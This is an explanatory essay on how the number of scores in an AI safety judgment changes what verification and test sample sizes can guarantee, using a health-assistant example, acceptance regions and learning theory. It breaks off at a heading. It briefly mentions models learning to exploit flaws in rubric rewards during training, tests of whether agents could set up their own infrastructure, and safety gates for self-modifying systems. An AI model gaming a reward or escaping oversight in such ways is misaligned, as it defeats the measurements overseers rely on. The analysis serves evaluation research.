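# How the dimensionality of a safety judgment changes what verification can guarantee

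## Safety judgments from one bit to many scores, and what verifying them means

A safety judgment is whatever an evaluator returns after examining an AI system or one of its outputs. The evaluator may be a person, a program or another AI model, and the judgment may range from one bit (safe or unsafe) to a large table of scores. Developers use these judgments to train models, compare them and decide whether to release them, so it matters how trustworthy the judgments are. In metrology, the science of measurement, the work of establishing that trust is called verification. JCGM's *2.44 verification*, an entry in the field's international vocabulary, defines it as "provision of objective evidence that a given item fulfils specified requirements". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from the US standards institute, describes consistent practices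 for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge.

Safety judgments with many scores tend to be harder to verify than judgments with one. The reason may be the number of scores, since an evaluator who gives ten scores has ten chances to be wrong. Or it may be that the scores also have to be judged together, because an answer can be unacceptable even if each of its scores looks tolerable on its own.

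### One assistant, ten criteria

Consider an assistant that answers health questions from the public. Such products exist. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, and *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that its errors may reach patients with no clinician in between. Suppose an evaluator reads the assistant's answers one at a time and asks ten things of each:

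1. It refers emergencies clearly.
2. It gives no dangerous advice.
3. It names the symptoms that should send the user to urgent care.
4. It does not alarm users over minor complaints.
5. It meets signs of self-harm with crisis contacts.
6. It relies on evidence-supported information.
7. It expresses no more certainty than the evidence allows.
8. It asks for missing information that could change the advice.
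9. It neither seeks nor reveals private data.
10. It uses language the user can follow.

Published work already uses criteria like these. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese medical models, has checklist questions on referral urgency, alarmism and language. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) lists safety specifications for health answers that cover self-harm, privacy and evidence. A sample rubric in *AMARIS* (2026) gives full weight to avoiding harmful medical advice. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) covers expressed uncertainty and the search for missing information.

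### Four kinds of judgment

The smallest judgment the evaluator can return is a *verdict*: this answer is safe, or it is unsafe.

A *graded score* places the answer on one ordered scale with L levels. Jiang and colleagues use five levels for emergency referral. An answer gets 1 if it fails to recognise a time-critical emergency plainly present in the case, 3 if it recommends a suitable route to care but leaves the urgency unclear, and 5 if the referral is timely, prominent and unambiguous. Such grades are only ordered, and ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft from two international standards bodies, notes that differences and ratios are not defined for properties of this kind. The step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 4 to 5, but averaging the grades assumes that it is. Jiang and colleagues allow averages but warn that an average is not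 evidence of equal spacing.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, usually with weights. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, distinguish holistic rubrics, under which the evaluator weighs everything at once and returns one score, from analytic rubrics, under which the evaluator scores each criterion separately. With ten yes-or-no criteria the analytic evaluator returns a string of ten verdicts, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible strings. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as a vector g with one entry per criterion, 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it does not. When all the weights w are positive, the usual summary is

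score = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_d g_d) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_d).

If "refers emergencies clearly" has weight 5 and the other nine criteria each have weight 1, an answer that fails only on emergencies scores 9/14, about 0.64, and an answer that fails only on language scores 13/14, about 0.93.

Finally, the evaluator can grade all ten criteria from 1 to 5 and keep the grades separate. This gives a *vector of scores*, with 5¹⁰ possible vectors, or nearly ten million. Vectors overlap with rubrics, since a rubric may also contain graded criteria, or even unordered categories, as Rao and Callison-Burch's software allows. In practice, people tend to combine a rubric's results into one number earlier than they do a vector's scores.

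### What "dimension" can mean

People use "dimension" for at least three quantities, and the claim that verification gets harder with dimension means something different for each. The first is the number of separate scores, d, which is 10 for the health assistant. The second is the number of levels on each score, L, which is 2 for a verdict and 5 for the grades above. The third is the number of independent things the scores measure, which can be much smaller than d when the scores rise and fall together.

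In *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026), an extreme case, language models graded student work on three supposedly separate qualities: coverage and accuracy, reasoning, and terminology. The correlations between the three scores ran from 0.82 to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the paper concludes that the scores largely capture a single construct. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026), human experts scored consulting reports on five criteria, and the correlations ran from 0.45 to 0.74. The paper suggests that two or three factors underlie these scores, but it does not include the factor analysis that could settle the number.

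One ordinary reason for this is that a better answer tends to be better in several respects at once, as *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) observes. Another is that one mistake can lower several scores. An assistant that fails to ask about a patient's medication loses marks for not asking, and may lose more for the resulting distorted picture of the patient. Jiang and colleagues tell raters to record such an error once and link it to every score it affects.

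However, correlation between two scores is a poor reason to drop one. Scores for clear referral and safe advice may correlate across a thousand routine questions, but an evaluator needs to catch the answer where they differ, such as one that sends the user to hospital and also recommends a drug the user must not take.

### Why one bit is often too little

If an evaluator says only "unsafe", nobody knows what to repair. Separate verdicts on each criterion locate the fault. Rao and Callison-Burch add that they expose unreliable criteria, since one can measure how well evaluators agree on each one. A single total score also hides these details. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the component scores alongside any composite because similar totals can conceal clinically important differences between models.

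A one-bit judgment also doesn't record how bad a failure is. A plain count of errors gives the same weight to an assistant underestimating an emergency, which may delay or rule out life-saving treatment, as to one overestimating a headache, which mostly wastes a clinic's time.

A system can become safer by becoming less helpful. An assistant that answers every question with "please see a doctor" gives no dangerous advice but helps almost nobody. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a version of this problem at OpenAI. Its earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, which worked badly for requests with both harmless and harmful uses, where a general answer is fine but a detailed one is dangerous. The newer training replaces that choice with a safety score between 0 and 1, whose middle values mark borderline, low-severity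 violations, and adds a separate score for helpfulness. With both scores, a developer can see when a model gives up helpfulness for safety, which a single verdict would not show.

Rao and Callison-Burch stress that rubrics require new choices about scales, weights and aggregation (the rule that combines several scores into one), and each of these choices can be wrong.

### LLM judges, reward models and reinforcement learning

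Human experts are slow and expensive, so *LLM judges* now do much of the evaluation. An LLM, or large language model, is a program that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of text, and a judge is an LLM instructed to evaluate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes three common formats: the judge gives one answer an absolute score, picks the better of two answers, or rates an answer against a reference. According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges that compare two answers are sensitive to the order in which they see them, and they favour longer answers and text they wrote themselves. The same paper treats applying a fixed rubric as a different task. Judges can also blur criteria together when they rate several at once. Rao and Callison-Burch's software therefore asks about each criterion in a separate call, so three judges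 and ten criteria take thirty calls per answer. It also lets the judge answer that it cannot assess a criterion.

A *reward model* is trained to return a score instead of text. Typically, developers show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to give the preferred answer the higher score. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) describes conventional reward models as combining everything people care about into one value. A *vector-valued reward model* returns several named scores. The one in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) rates an answer from 0 to 100 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty, complexity and verbosity. Multi-Head ProbeRM produces five scores and averages them equally. An earlier model, ArmoRM, produces nineteen, which a learned component weights according to the user's prompt.

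*Reinforcement learning* uses these scores to train a model. Over many rounds, the model writes answers, each answer receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) describes how developers have based rewards on human preferences, feedback from other AI models, automatic checks where a task has a checkable answer, and, more recently, rubrics. Common training methods need one number per answer, so a rubric's verdicts have to be combined, most often as a weighted sum. That number is only a proxy for what the developer wants. During training, the model can learn to exploit a scoring flaw that would only make a one-off evaluation less precise.

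### The acceptance region

Safety scores must eventually lead to a decision to accept or reject. Engineers have long had a standard way to make this decision for a single measured quantity. ISO/IEC (2012), a guide to conformity assessment, describes an *acceptance interval* of permissible measured values, with limits that balance the risk of accepting a bad item against the risk of rejecting a good one. With several scores, the interval becomes an *acceptance region*, the set of score vectors that count as safe enough.

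The grid shows two of the health assistant's scores, each from 1 to 5, with emergency referral on the horizontal axis and harm avoidance (the grade for giving no dangerous advice) on the vertical. The marked cells are acceptable.

```
      Box               Half-plane          Irregular

 5  . . . # #         5  . # # # #        5  . . # # #
 4  . . . # #         4  . . # # #        4  . . # # #
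 3  . . . # #         3  . . . # #        3  . . . # #
 2  . . . . .         2  . . . . #        2  . . . . .
 1  . . . . .         1  . . . . .        1  . . . . .
    1 2 3 4 5            1 2 3 4 5           1 2 3 4 5
```

The box requires a score of at least 4 on referral and at least 3 on harm avoidance. Because it has one threshold per score, the region is *separable*, meaning that a checker can test each score on its own.

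The half-plane requires the two scores to total at least 7. It therefore accepts an answer with a perfect referral and a 2 on harm avoidance, which on Jiang and colleagues' scale means that the answer left out a caveat essential for this patient. This kind of aggregation is *compensatory*, meaning that strength on one criterion offsets weakness on another. Under *conjunctive* aggregation, every criterion in a group must hold for the group to count. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) draws this contrast for rubric rewards. The clinical-safety scale in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) explicitly rules out compensation, so offering crisis resources for a mental health concern does not make up for missing a medical emergency in the same conversation.

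The irregular region starts from the same sum but removes every answer with a 2 or lower on either score. Medical evaluators favor mixed rules like this. *GAPS* (2025) computes a weighted sum of credits and penalties but sets the score to zero if the answer contains any critical error, and Jiang and colleagues keep a separate safety flag that remains even when the composite score is high. Boundaries can also be curved. Yuan and colleagues multiply safety by helpfulness to get their training reward. If the threshold for that product were 0.5, a fully safe answer would need a helpfulness of at least 0.5, and an answer with safety 0.8 would need at least 0.625.

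The wording of a rule can mislead readers about which scores pass. Asthana and colleagues accept a consulting report when none of its five criteria scores 0, the average is at least 2.5 out of 3, and the report passes at least 80% of a set of automatic checks. The ban on zeros is redundant, because a report with one zero can collect at most 12 points from the other four criteria, for an average of 2.4, which is already too low. A report with four 3s and a 1 averages 2.6 and meets both conditions on the criteria. A developer who sets thresholds for releasing a model also has to choose how to combine scores, and has the same reason to work out which cases the rule lets through.

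### Five things verification can promise

Someone who claims to have verified the health assistant's safety scores might mean that *a single judgment is correct*, for example that an answer graded 2 on referral deserves a 2. This requires a standard, without which it is unclear what "correct" refers to. Jiang and colleagues ask case authors to write one before seeing any responses, specifying the hazards, unacceptable actions, time limits and acceptable alternatives.

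A regulator will usually care more about the system than about one answer, and will want assurance that *a failure rate lies below a bound*, for instance that the assistant mishandles fewer than one emergency in a thousand. This guarantee is statistical, because testers draw a sample of questions and their conclusion holds, at a stated confidence level, for questions like those in the sample. With ten criteria, testers must also say whether the bound applies to each of ten separate failure rates or to the single rate at which answers fall outside the acceptance region.

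*Consistency* requires only that judgments not contradict one another. If a judge ranks answer A above B, B above C and C above A, we can tell it has made a mistake without knowing which answer is best. But consistent judgments can still be wrong, since a judge that gives every answer a 3 is consistent.

*Reproducibility* means that independent evaluators reach the same result. For a single verdict, the meaning of "the same" is obvious. For ten grades, it could mean agreement on every grade, agreement to within one level, or agreement on the final decision alone, and these standards can differ greatly in strictness. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested their rubric for agreement between raters. Agreement also does not establish that a result is correct, since three clinicians who learned the same outdated guideline will make the same mistake. *Principles and Guidelines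 for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that reproducibility does not imply that findings are correct or robust.

The remaining promise is that *the final decision follows from the scores*. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from Britain's accreditation body, requires a rule that explains how a measured value leads to a decision and how measurement uncertainty affects it. Several scores may not determine a decision until someone adds a preference between them. If one version of the assistant scores 5 on referral and 3 on harm avoidance, and another scores 3 and 5, neither is at least as good as the other on both, so the scores alone do not determine a winner. A judge who picks one anyway is adding their own weighting of the scores. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) faults earlier work on rubric evaluation for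 ignoring whether a rubric identifies any winner at all.

The acceptance region determines how far these promises can be split into smaller ones. Suppose an evaluator misreads a true 4 on referral as a 3. Under the box, that error causes any answer that would otherwise have passed to fail. Under the irregular region, it changes nothing if harm avoidance is 5 but reverses the decision if harm avoidance is 3, so the referral score alone isn't enough to tell whether the error changed the decision.

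## How many tests a guarantee needs

Suppose testers want to show that the health assistant mishandles fewer than one question in a thousand. They draw n questions at random from the kind that users ask, and an evaluator whose verdicts they trust finds every answer safe. If the assistant's true failure rate were p, a record this clean would occur with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 5% for any p of 0.001 or more, which gives

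(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2.

So the testers need 2,995 clean tests. An assistant that fails at least once in a thousand questions would pass them all at most one time in twenty. For a small failure rate p, the number of tests needed is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three, so a tenfold cut in the tolerated rate requires ten times as many tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the rule to a failure rate of one in a billion, which requires roughly three billion clean runs. The paper also describes how to reduce the number of tests for software by proving that most inputs are safe and sampling only the rest. If the unproved inputs turn up once in a thousand runs, about three million clean samples of them are enough.

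Few AI safety evaluations are large enough to support even the modest claim that a system's failure rate is below 0.1%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts, and found none large enough. Seven of the eight have at least 299 prompts, which is enough to support a claim of 1% if every test is clean.

The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble the ones users will ask. Kaur found that, by standard measures of text similarity, prompts from two well-known suites were over three times as similar to each other as to real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't measure how closely the suites resemble real attacks.

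It also assumes that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and an assistant that handles one paraphrase will probably handle the next. With m prompts per template and a correlation of ρ between their results, n prompts are equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, testers would need about 5,690 prompts instead of 2,995.

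Tests that better separate unsafe models from acceptable ones can reduce the number needed. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign, in which experts actively try to provoke harm, that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One such campaign that fails to provoke harm is as informative as about 4,400 benchmark prompts that produce no harm, when the prompts are used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. These success rates are hypothetical, and developers would have to measure the real ones on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable.

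### Ten verdicts on each answer

Now suppose the evaluator returns ten verdicts per answer, and the testers want 95% confidence that all ten failure rates are below 0.1%. The usual tool is the *union bound*: the probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. If the claim about each rate has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of the ten claims is wrong is at most 5%. Replacing 0.05 with 0.005 in the formula above gives 5,296 tests.

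Ten times as many criteria therefore require only about 77% more tests, because the number of tests depends on the permitted error only through its logarithm. Twenty criteria would require 5,989 tests. In the example above, writing ten paraphrases per template increases the number of tests needed slightly more than adding nine criteria does.

Testing takes many more prompts if each criterion needs its own set. Asking the assistant about a mild cold reveals little about how it responds to signs of self-harm. Ten separate sets of 5,296 prompts total 52,960, and most of the increase comes from covering ten kinds of question.

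If the evaluator scores every answer on all ten criteria and finds no failures, however, the testers need fewer than 5,296 tests, because they can treat "no criterion failed" as a single verdict. If 2,995 answers in a row pass every criterion, the zero-failure bound implies that fewer than one answer in a thousand fails any of them. The failure rate on a single criterion can't be higher than that, so the same 2,995 tests bound all ten rates. The argument also works for a hundred criteria, but it assumes the verdicts are correct, and correlated judge errors can undermine that assumption.

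These rates are shares of all questions. If 1% of users' questions involve self-harm, an overall failure rate of 0.1% still allows the assistant to fail on one in ten self-harm questions. Testers who want a low failure rate on those questions have to sample them separately, whether they record one verdict or ten.

The extra tests required by the union bound let testers certify each criterion separately. Suppose they plan to certify every criterion with a clean record, even if others have failures. If the ten criteria fail independently, each at the 0.1% limit, testers who run 2,995 tests would wrongly certify at least one criterion about 40% of the time. With 5,296 tests, the chance is at most 5%. The vector becomes useful once failures occur. If forty answers use language that users can't follow, testers can't certify anything from the combined verdict, but they can use the vector to certify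 any of the other nine criteria with a clean record.

A criterion can also pass with a few failures, but this takes more tests. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control policies for simulated robots, computes the number of test episodes needed to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. It takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. At the health assistant's stricter standard, allowing one failure raises the requirement from 2,995 tests to about 4,740. The testers have to choose the sample size in advance, because anyone who keeps testing until the system passes will eventually certify a bad one. Some methods remain valid under continuous monitoring, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* finds that they increase the number of tests only by a small factor.

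A developer also needs the vector when the criteria have different limits. The developer might tolerate dangerous advice in one answer in 10,000, which takes 29,956 clean tests to check, and difficult language in one in 50, which takes 149. An assistant whose language is too difficult in 1% of answers would meet the second limit but would practically never produce 2,995 answers in a row without a failure.

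The guarantee from a clean record can also depend on how the verdicts are combined. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. Evaluators divide the task into milestones, start the agent just before each one, and record whether it gets past. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the evaluators want to claim with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%.

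If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports the claim for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same forty results support the claim for only 10, although the number of verdicts is still four. An agent that has to start over must pass four milestones in a row. If its chance at each is p, its chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly Bp⁴. An agent that keeps its progress can pass them one at a time, so its chance is roughly (Bp)⁴/24, which grows much faster with B. Both limits assume that the agent never does better at a milestone in deployment than in testing, which the tests can't establish.

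### Grades on an ordered scale

A grade from 1 to 5 contains four verdicts: at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and 5. Testers may want to know the pass rate at each of these thresholds, perhaps because nobody has yet decided which one to require. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers them all together. For n independent grades, the probability that the observed pass rate is off by more than ε at any threshold is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05, with ε = 0.01, gives

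n = ln 40 / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,445.

Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for a single threshold fixed in advance, gives the same number. A more precise calculation for one threshold lowers it to about 9,604, so choosing the threshold afterwards at most doubles the sample. The number of levels doesn't appear in the formula, so a scale with 100 levels needs no more tests than one with five. Extra thresholds add so little because they are nested. Every answer that scores at least 4 also scores at least 3, so the errors at different thresholds tend to move together. The inequality uses only the order of the grades, so the steps between them needn't be equal.

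These samples are larger than 2,995 because measuring an unknown rate to within ε takes a number of tests proportional to 1/ε², whereas bounding a failure rate below p with no observed failures takes a number proportional to 1/p. For ten graded criteria, a union bound over ten DKW inequalities gives 29,958 tests, about 62% more than for one criterion.

### Acceptance regions learned from data

So far, the testers have known in advance which score vectors are acceptable. Each answer then either passes or fails, so 2,995 tests without a failure bound the failure rate, whatever the shape of the acceptance region. The shape matters when the region has to be learned from data. Suppose a developer asks clinicians to mark score vectors as acceptable or unacceptable and then fits a rule to their marks. If the developer's family of rules is flexible enough to fit any set of marks, a good fit is no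 reason to trust the rule on new cases.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility. A family of rules *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of marking its points "accept" or "reject", some rule in the family produces those marks. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

A threshold rule accepts if the score is at least t. Depending on t, it can accept or reject any single score. But no threshold accepts the lower of two scores and rejects the higher, so the VC dimension of these rules is 1.

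Boxes, which set one threshold for each of d scores, have VC dimension d. They can shatter d vectors that each have one low score, all on different criteria, because each threshold then determines whether one vector is accepted. They can't shatter d + 1 vectors, because choosing a vector with the lowest score on each criterion takes at most d of them, and any box that accepts those must also accept any vector left over.

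Weighted sums with a cut-off produce half-spaces, whose VC dimension is d + 1 when the weights may take any sign. Half-spaces shatter the set made up of the zero vector and the d vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. They can't shatter any set of d + 2 points because, by Radon's theorem, any such set in d dimensions can be split into two groups whose convex hulls meet. A group's convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains it. A half-space that accepted every point in one group and rejected every point in the other would also accept all of the first hull and reject all of the second, which is impossible where the hulls meet.

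The theorem comes from counting equations. Requiring d + 2 coefficients to sum to zero, and the points weighted by those coefficients to sum to zero, gives d + 1 equations in d + 2 unknowns, so there is a solution in which not all coefficients are zero. The points with positive coefficients form one group and the remaining points form the other. On the health assistant's grid, the score pairs (2, 2) and (4, 4) have the same midpoint, (3, 3), as (2, 4) and (4, 2), so no weighted sum of the two scores can accept the first two pairs and reject the others.

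The most flexible family of rules can accept or reject each pass/fail pattern independently. With d criteria there are 2^d patterns, so the VC dimension is 2^d. Many of these rules are absurd because they would reject an answer for passing an extra criterion. Excluding them reduces the dimension for ten criteria from 1,024 to 252, the number of patterns with exactly five passes. For twenty criteria it is still 184,756.

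*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) gives a bound, with an explicit constant, for calculating sample sizes from these dimensions. If some rule in the family reproduces the clinicians' marks perfectly, 9.64 × (D + log(2/δ)) / ε marked examples are enough to learn a rule with an error rate of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. For accept-or-reject rules, D is the VC dimension. The table uses natural logarithms, an error rate of 1% and 95% confidence.

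| Family of acceptance regions | VC dimension | Examples, d = 10 | Examples, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold on one score | 1 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Box, one threshold per score | d | 13,200 | 22,800 |
| Half-space, weighted sum | d + 1 | 14,200 | 23,800 |
| Any set of patterns where extra passes never hurt | 252 or 184,756 | 246,000 | 178 million |
| Any set of patterns | 2^d | 991,000 | 1.01 billion |

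These numbers of tests are sufficient, but the true requirements may be well below them, so the growth matters more than the individual entries. Learning a compensatory rule takes hardly more tests than learning separate thresholds, and doubling the number of criteria adds about 70% to either. The same doubling multiplies the last row by a thousand, because that row involves no assumptions about how the scores should combine.

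If the clinicians disagree with one another, there may be no rule that reproduces all their marks. The number of examples needed then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013, *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*). At an error ε of 1%, that can mean a hundred times as many examples.

### Learning the whole joint distribution

A developer might instead estimate how often each of the 2^d patterns occurs and choose the region later. Anyone could then calculate the pass rate of any region from these estimates. The natural measure of error is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between true and estimated probability over all sets of patterns. As *How Does Independence Help Generalization?* (2022) explains, a small distance guarantees accurate averages for every function with values between 0 and 1, which includes every acceptance rule.

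That generality takes many tests. A formula in *Pure Exploration Bandit Problem with General Reward Functions Depending on Full Distributions* (2021) implies that (ln(1/δ) + k/2) / ε² tests are enough for k patterns. For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, that is about 5.1 million tests for ten criteria and 5.2 billion for twenty. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) also gives a number of tests that grows as k/ε², and states that with infinitely many patterns, no sample size works for every distribution.

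Checking a table takes fewer tests than learning one. If the developer knows the pattern frequencies for last year's assistant, checking whether the new version has the same ones takes on the order of √k/ε² tests, because repeated patterns reveal a mismatch long before most patterns have appeared. Leaving out constants, that is about 320,000 tests for ten criteria and ten million for twenty.

Developers need far fewer tests if they only want to bound the probability of each pattern they haven't seen. At most 1,000 patterns can each have a probability of 0.1% or more, since probabilities sum to one. A union bound over those 1,000 shows that after 9,899 tests, with 95% confidence, every pattern that never appeared has a probability below 0.1%. The number of tests is the same for twenty criteria as for two hundred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential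 sampling design* (2026) develops intervals for the largest probability among unseen patterns and describes safety certification, where testers often monitor many possible failures and see none, as a related problem. The guarantee covers each unseen pattern separately, so many rare patterns could still add up to a substantial risk. The zero-failure bound on "no criterion failed" is the right bound for their total probability.

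### When the judge has to learn

LLM judges and reward models learn to score from labelled answers. For a judge with two labels, the VC dimension of the family of possible judges determines how many labelled answers are needed, up to constants and minor factors. A judge that returns ten binary verdicts has 1,024 possible labels, one for each combination of verdicts.

The *Natarajan dimension* extends the VC dimension to more than two labels. A family of judges shatters a set of answers if each answer can be given two different candidate labels so that, for every way of picking one candidate per answer, some judge in the family assigns exactly those labels. The Natarajan dimension is the size of the largest set the family shatters. Daniely and colleagues show that with k labels, this dimension determines the required number of examples up to a factor of order ln k and a smaller factor that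 depends on the error rate. The result covers any method that picks a judge with the fewest errors on the training examples.

The logarithmic factor grows in proportion to the number of criteria, because the number of possible labels grows exponentially as criteria are added. Ten yes-or-no criteria, for example, give 1,024 possible labels, and the base-2 logarithm of 1,024 is 10. Training a separate yes-or-no judge for each criterion leads to a similar result by simpler reasoning. If ten judges are each allowed a tenth of the permitted error, each needs roughly ten times as many labelled answers as a single judge allowed all of it, but they can all learn from the same answers. The Natarajan dimension can also grow as criteria are added, if the family includes more complicated judges for them.

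Accepting near misses helps less than one might expect. *Characterizing the Multiclass Learnability of Forgiving 0-1 Loss Functions* (Trauger, Trauger and Tewari, 2025) studies judges for which several labels can count as correct. Suppose a judge grades from 1 to 5, and a grade within one level of the clinician's counts as correct. The judge never needs to give a 1 or a 5, because a 2 is right whenever a 1 would be, and a 4 is right whenever a 5 would be. The grades 2, 3 and 4 are each right in a different set of cases. These sets overlap heavily, but the theory still treats the three grades as distinct labels, because the hardest cases may be the ones where they differ.

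When the number of possible labels is unbounded, fitting the data no longer guarantees learning. Daniely and colleagues show that two methods can both fit the training examples perfectly, but only one learns. Suppose each judge in a family responds to an answer with either "fine" or a comment that identifies the judge, and the true judge writes "fine" on everything. One method picks that judge. Another picks a judge who writes "fine" on the training answers and a comment on all others. Both choices fit the examples, but the second is wrong on every new answer. A sensible method can still learn this family, because a single comment in the training data would reveal the true judge.

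The Natarajan dimension also stops being a reliable guide. Its replacement is the DS dimension, which Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz introduced in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (2014). It looks for a finite collection of labellings in which every labelling has a neighbour in each direction, meaning another labelling in the collection that differs on that one answer only. The DS dimension is the largest number of answers for which the family contains such a collection. Take two answers, with labels a, b or c for the first and 1, 2 or 3 for the second, and these six labellings:

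a1, b1, b2, c2, c3, a3.

Changing only the first label of a1 gives b1, and changing only the second gives a3. Either label can likewise be changed alone in every other labelling to give another on the list, so the DS dimension is 2. But the Natarajan dimension is 1, because the list doesn't contain all four combinations of any two first labels with any two second labels.

*A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability* (Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues, 2022) proved that a family is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. It also constructed a family with Natarajan dimension 1 that no method can learn. Pabbaraju has since shown that when some judge in the family is perfect, the number of examples needed is of order (DS + log(1/δ)) / ε. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (Cohen, Erez and colleagues, 2025) found that when no judge is perfect, the Natarajan dimension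 controls the larger term, which grows with 1/ε², and the DS dimension controls a term that grows with 1/ε.

Real rubrics have finitely many labels, so the failures in this part of the theory don't apply to them. Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2025) note in *On the Computability of Multiclass PAC Learning* that a finite Natarajan dimension is enough for learning when there are finitely many labels. A judge that writes free-text critiques is closer to the case where the number of labels is unbounded.

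### A hard problem with a one-bit answer

A one-bit judgment can also be hard to guarantee. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A gate accepts or rejects each change. Its designer wants the gate to keep accepting good changes without limit, while the expected number of unsafe changes it accepts stays finite however long the system runs.

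Scrivens proves that a gate that classifies changes by their measured features can't achieve both under three assumptions. First, any set of feature values that safe changes can produce could also come from unsafe ones. Second, the distributions of feature values for safe and unsafe changes are not too far apart, as measured by the Rényi divergence. Third, the permitted rate of false acceptances shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ at step n, for some p greater than 1. At each step, the acceptance rate for safe changes is then at most a constant times a power of the false acceptance rate, so it must approach zero as the false acceptance rate does.

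In one example, the features of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves whose averages are one standard deviation apart, and the designer allows the risks of false acceptance to add up to 1 over a million steps. The gate's threshold must be about 4.75 standard deviations above the average unsafe change. This is 3.75 above the average safe change, so only about 87 safe changes in a million would pass.

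Scrivens compares this with a gate that relies on proof. The gate starts from parameters already known to be safe by a margin m on a list of situations, and from a limit L on how much the system's behaviour can shift per unit of change in the parameters. It accepts only changes smaller than m/L, which cannot use up the margin. If half of a million safe proposals are that small, it accepts 500,000 of them.

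Both gates output one bit, so the size of the output can't explain the difference. The second gate accepts a region that contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, and the overlap assumption rules out such a region for the first gate. The second gate must therefore use information that the first gate's features leave out, and a classifier that measured the same distance could apply the same rule. The theorem is better read as a limit on gates whose features don't fully separate safe changes from unsafe ones than as a limit on classification in general.

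Scrivens lists other cases where the limits may not bind, such as parameters that take only discrete values, or short runs of perhaps a hundred steps with a generous risk budget. The proof-based gate also has conditions. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 adjustable parameters, all 50 sampled changes inside the permitted radius were safe, but Scrivens estimated L instead of proving it. "Safe" also meant only that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. That is a far simpler property than any of the ten on the health assistant's list.

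## Joint feasibility and reproducibility in several dimensions

A developer who can still adjust the health assistant needs a version that meets every requirement at once. Such a version may not exist, even if each requirement is easy to meet on its own.

Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, imagine a chatbot with two versions. The strict version gives harmful replies to 0.2% of risky prompts but refuses 12% of harmless requests. The lenient version gives harmful replies to 1% of risky prompts and refuses 2% of harmless requests. The developer can send each conversation to one of them at random, so the only choice is what share goes to the strict version. A safety team that allows harmful replies to 0.5% of risky prompts needs a share of at least 62.5%. A hospital that allows refusals of 9% of harmless requests needs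 a share of at most 70%. A share of two thirds satisfies both. But if a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%, the share has to be at least 87.5%, which is above the hospital's limit.

Each requirement here is an interval on a line, and the hospital's and the regulator's don't overlap. On a line, requirements that can't all be met together always include two that conflict. If every two intervals in a collection overlap, then the one with the largest left end overlaps the one with the smallest right end, so the largest left end can't exceed the smallest right end. That left end therefore lies in every interval, since no interval starts after it or stops before it.

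### Helly's theorem

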